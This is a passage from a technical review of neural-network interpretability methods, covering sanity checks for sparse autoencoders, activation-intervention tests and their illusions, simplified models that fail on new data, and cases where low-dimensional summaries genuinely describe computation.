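*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) trained autoencoders several times with different seeds. On a randomly initialised GPT-2, the feature descriptions again scored well, but the features did not recur from one autoencoder to the next. Checking whether features recur is therefore a useful second test, alongside scoring their descriptions.

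Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the autoencoder instead of the transformer. They trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B with some components kept at or near their random starting values. Descriptions of the resulting features scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. On a test of targeted changes to the model's behaviour, the partly random autoencoders scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72. A readable description is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the features the model uses.

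They also tested autoencoders on artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. In the distribution the researchers used, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity, so a method can explain most of the variance while missing most of the features.

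*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends comparing every finding with a random network, but calls this a low bar. The massive activations would pass this test because a random copy would lack them, yet they may encode nothing about a text's content.

### Keeping and removing components

A more direct test is to change the activations and see what happens to the output. Let h be an activation vector, μ the mean, and V a matrix whose columns are the chosen directions, at right angles and of length 1. Researchers can keep only those directions or remove them:

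$$h_{\text{keep}}=\mu+VV^{\top}(h-\mu),\qquad h_{\text{remove}}=h-VV^{\top}(h-\mu)$$

Both formulas keep the mean. Setting the component along a direction to zero would also remove any constant the model depends on, such as the massive activations.

The first test shows whether the chosen directions are enough for a behaviour, and the second shows whether the behaviour needs them. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the top two components of a network trained on both features, its accuracy remained perfect on the easy feature but was at chance on the hard one. Accuracy on the hard feature did not improve until they kept at least four components. Removing the top components reduced accuracy more on the easy feature than on the hard one.

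Removing a component that holds half of the variance is a large disturbance, so it could do damage whatever the component represents. The test therefore needs a control disturbance of the same size. Removing a random direction is too small a disturbance, because in a 1,000-unit layer it holds only 0.1% of the variance on average. For a middle-ranking component, researchers can instead remove random mixtures of stronger and weaker components that have the same variance as the one being tested. For example, an equal mixture of components with variances of 9 and 1 has a variance of 5. No other direction has as much variance as the first component unless there is a tie, so its control has to be several directions with the same total variance, or added noise of the same size.

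Changing the activations can also mislead researchers about which directions a network uses. Suppose the coordinate along direction A is 1 when a feature is present and −1 when it is absent, but has no effect on the output. The coordinate along direction B affects the output but is always 0. For an input without the feature, a researcher replaces the activations' value along the diagonal between A and B with the value from an input that has the feature. This raises both coordinates by 1. The output changes because B is now 1, which never happens in normal use.

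Makelov and colleagues warned of such "interpretability illusions" in 2023. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, answer that the definition of an illusion also covers explanations that seem reasonable, and that the illusions found in practice came from how the experiments were trained and evaluated. PCA would choose A in this example, and removing A would correctly show no effect. The risk of an illusion is greater when researchers search for the direction that changes the output most.

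Even a sound test covers only the directions that someone tries. Lampinen and colleagues note that researchers often choose these directions with PCA or regression, which reintroduces the bias towards high variance. A strong intervention on one feature can also mask the contribution of others, so that a single mechanism seems to explain everything.

A system could in principle compute with features that no simple method can find. Homomorphic encryption, for example, lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. It is too slow for many practical uses, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that similar limits may push neural networks towards simpler codes.

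### Simplifications that fail on new data

A few components can reproduce a network's behaviour on familiar inputs but fail on others. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to close brackets in the right order, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. They used singular value decomposition, which finds the strongest directions much as PCA does, to simplify the transformers' keys and queries. These vectors determine which earlier tokens each token attends to.

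With only four of the 32 dimensions, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from the training data. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified version often disagreed with it. Even with eight dimensions, the simplified network failed in some cases at nesting depths 11 and 12 that the original handled correctly, so studying only the simplified version would have led someone to underestimate the original.

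When Friedman and colleagues instead made each token attend only to the highest-scoring earlier token, the simplified network did slightly better than the original on deeper nesting.

They found a similar problem in larger transformers trained to complete Java code. Keeping only 16 of the 64 dimensions in an attention head changed more predictions in other programming languages than in Java. The worst case was a head that seemed to help copy words from earlier in the code. After they simplified it, the network agreed with the original on 75% of repeated words in Java, but as few as 61% in other languages. More deeply nested Java code showed no such gap, so unfamiliar inputs don't always reveal a missing feature.

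One explanation is that the components were computed from familiar data. If so, including new inputs in the fit might help. But later results from Lampinen and colleagues suggest this may not be enough. If a rare or difficult feature has little variance, it can fall outside the top components even when the data include it. A convincing test therefore compares the full and simplified networks on inputs that require different features, as well as on a held-out part of the original data.

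### When low-dimensional summaries work

In some networks, a few directions really do describe the computation. Consider a recurrent network whose activity x changes over time as

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-x+m\,(n\cdot x)+b\,u(t)$$

where u is incoming evidence and m, n and b are fixed vectors. However many units the network has, they influence one another only through the single number n·x. If n·m = 1, this number changes at the rate (n·b)u, so it keeps a running total of the evidence. When the evidence stops, the activity settles on the line along m, at a point that represents the total. A PCA plot would show this line.

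The equation also predicts the effects of interventions. Pushing the activity along m should change the total permanently, while a push at right angles to n should fade without affecting the total. If a trained network responds this way, the line is part of its computation.

*The geometry of cognition* (Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool, 2026) describes recurrent networks as testbeds for hypotheses of this kind. In a well-known example from 2013, Valerio Mante, David Sussillo and colleagues trained a network to judge either the motion or the colour of dots, depending on a context signal. As evidence accumulated, the network's activity moved along a line. A brief pulse of relevant evidence left the activity further along the line, while after a pulse of irrelevant evidence it returned to where it had started. Both kinds of evidence made the activity vary, so variance alone would not have shown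 which one determined the decision.

Experiments on brains have also supported low-dimensional descriptions. In 2014, Patrick Sadtler and colleagues let monkeys move a cursor with their brain activity and then changed how that activity controlled it. The monkeys learned the new control much more easily if it used their existing patterns of activity than if it required new ones. So the main directions of activity predicted what the animals could learn within a session.

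PR itself can track behaviour in a simple setting. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, small networks with compressed activations tended to follow the general rule and miss its exceptions. Introducing the exceptions gradually led to less compressed activations, and 51% of the networks learned both the rule and the exceptions, compared with 29% when the exceptions were common at first and then became rare. However, the order of training could have changed the activations and the behaviour separately. Changing the dimensionality directly while keeping the order fixed would test whether compression causes the errors.
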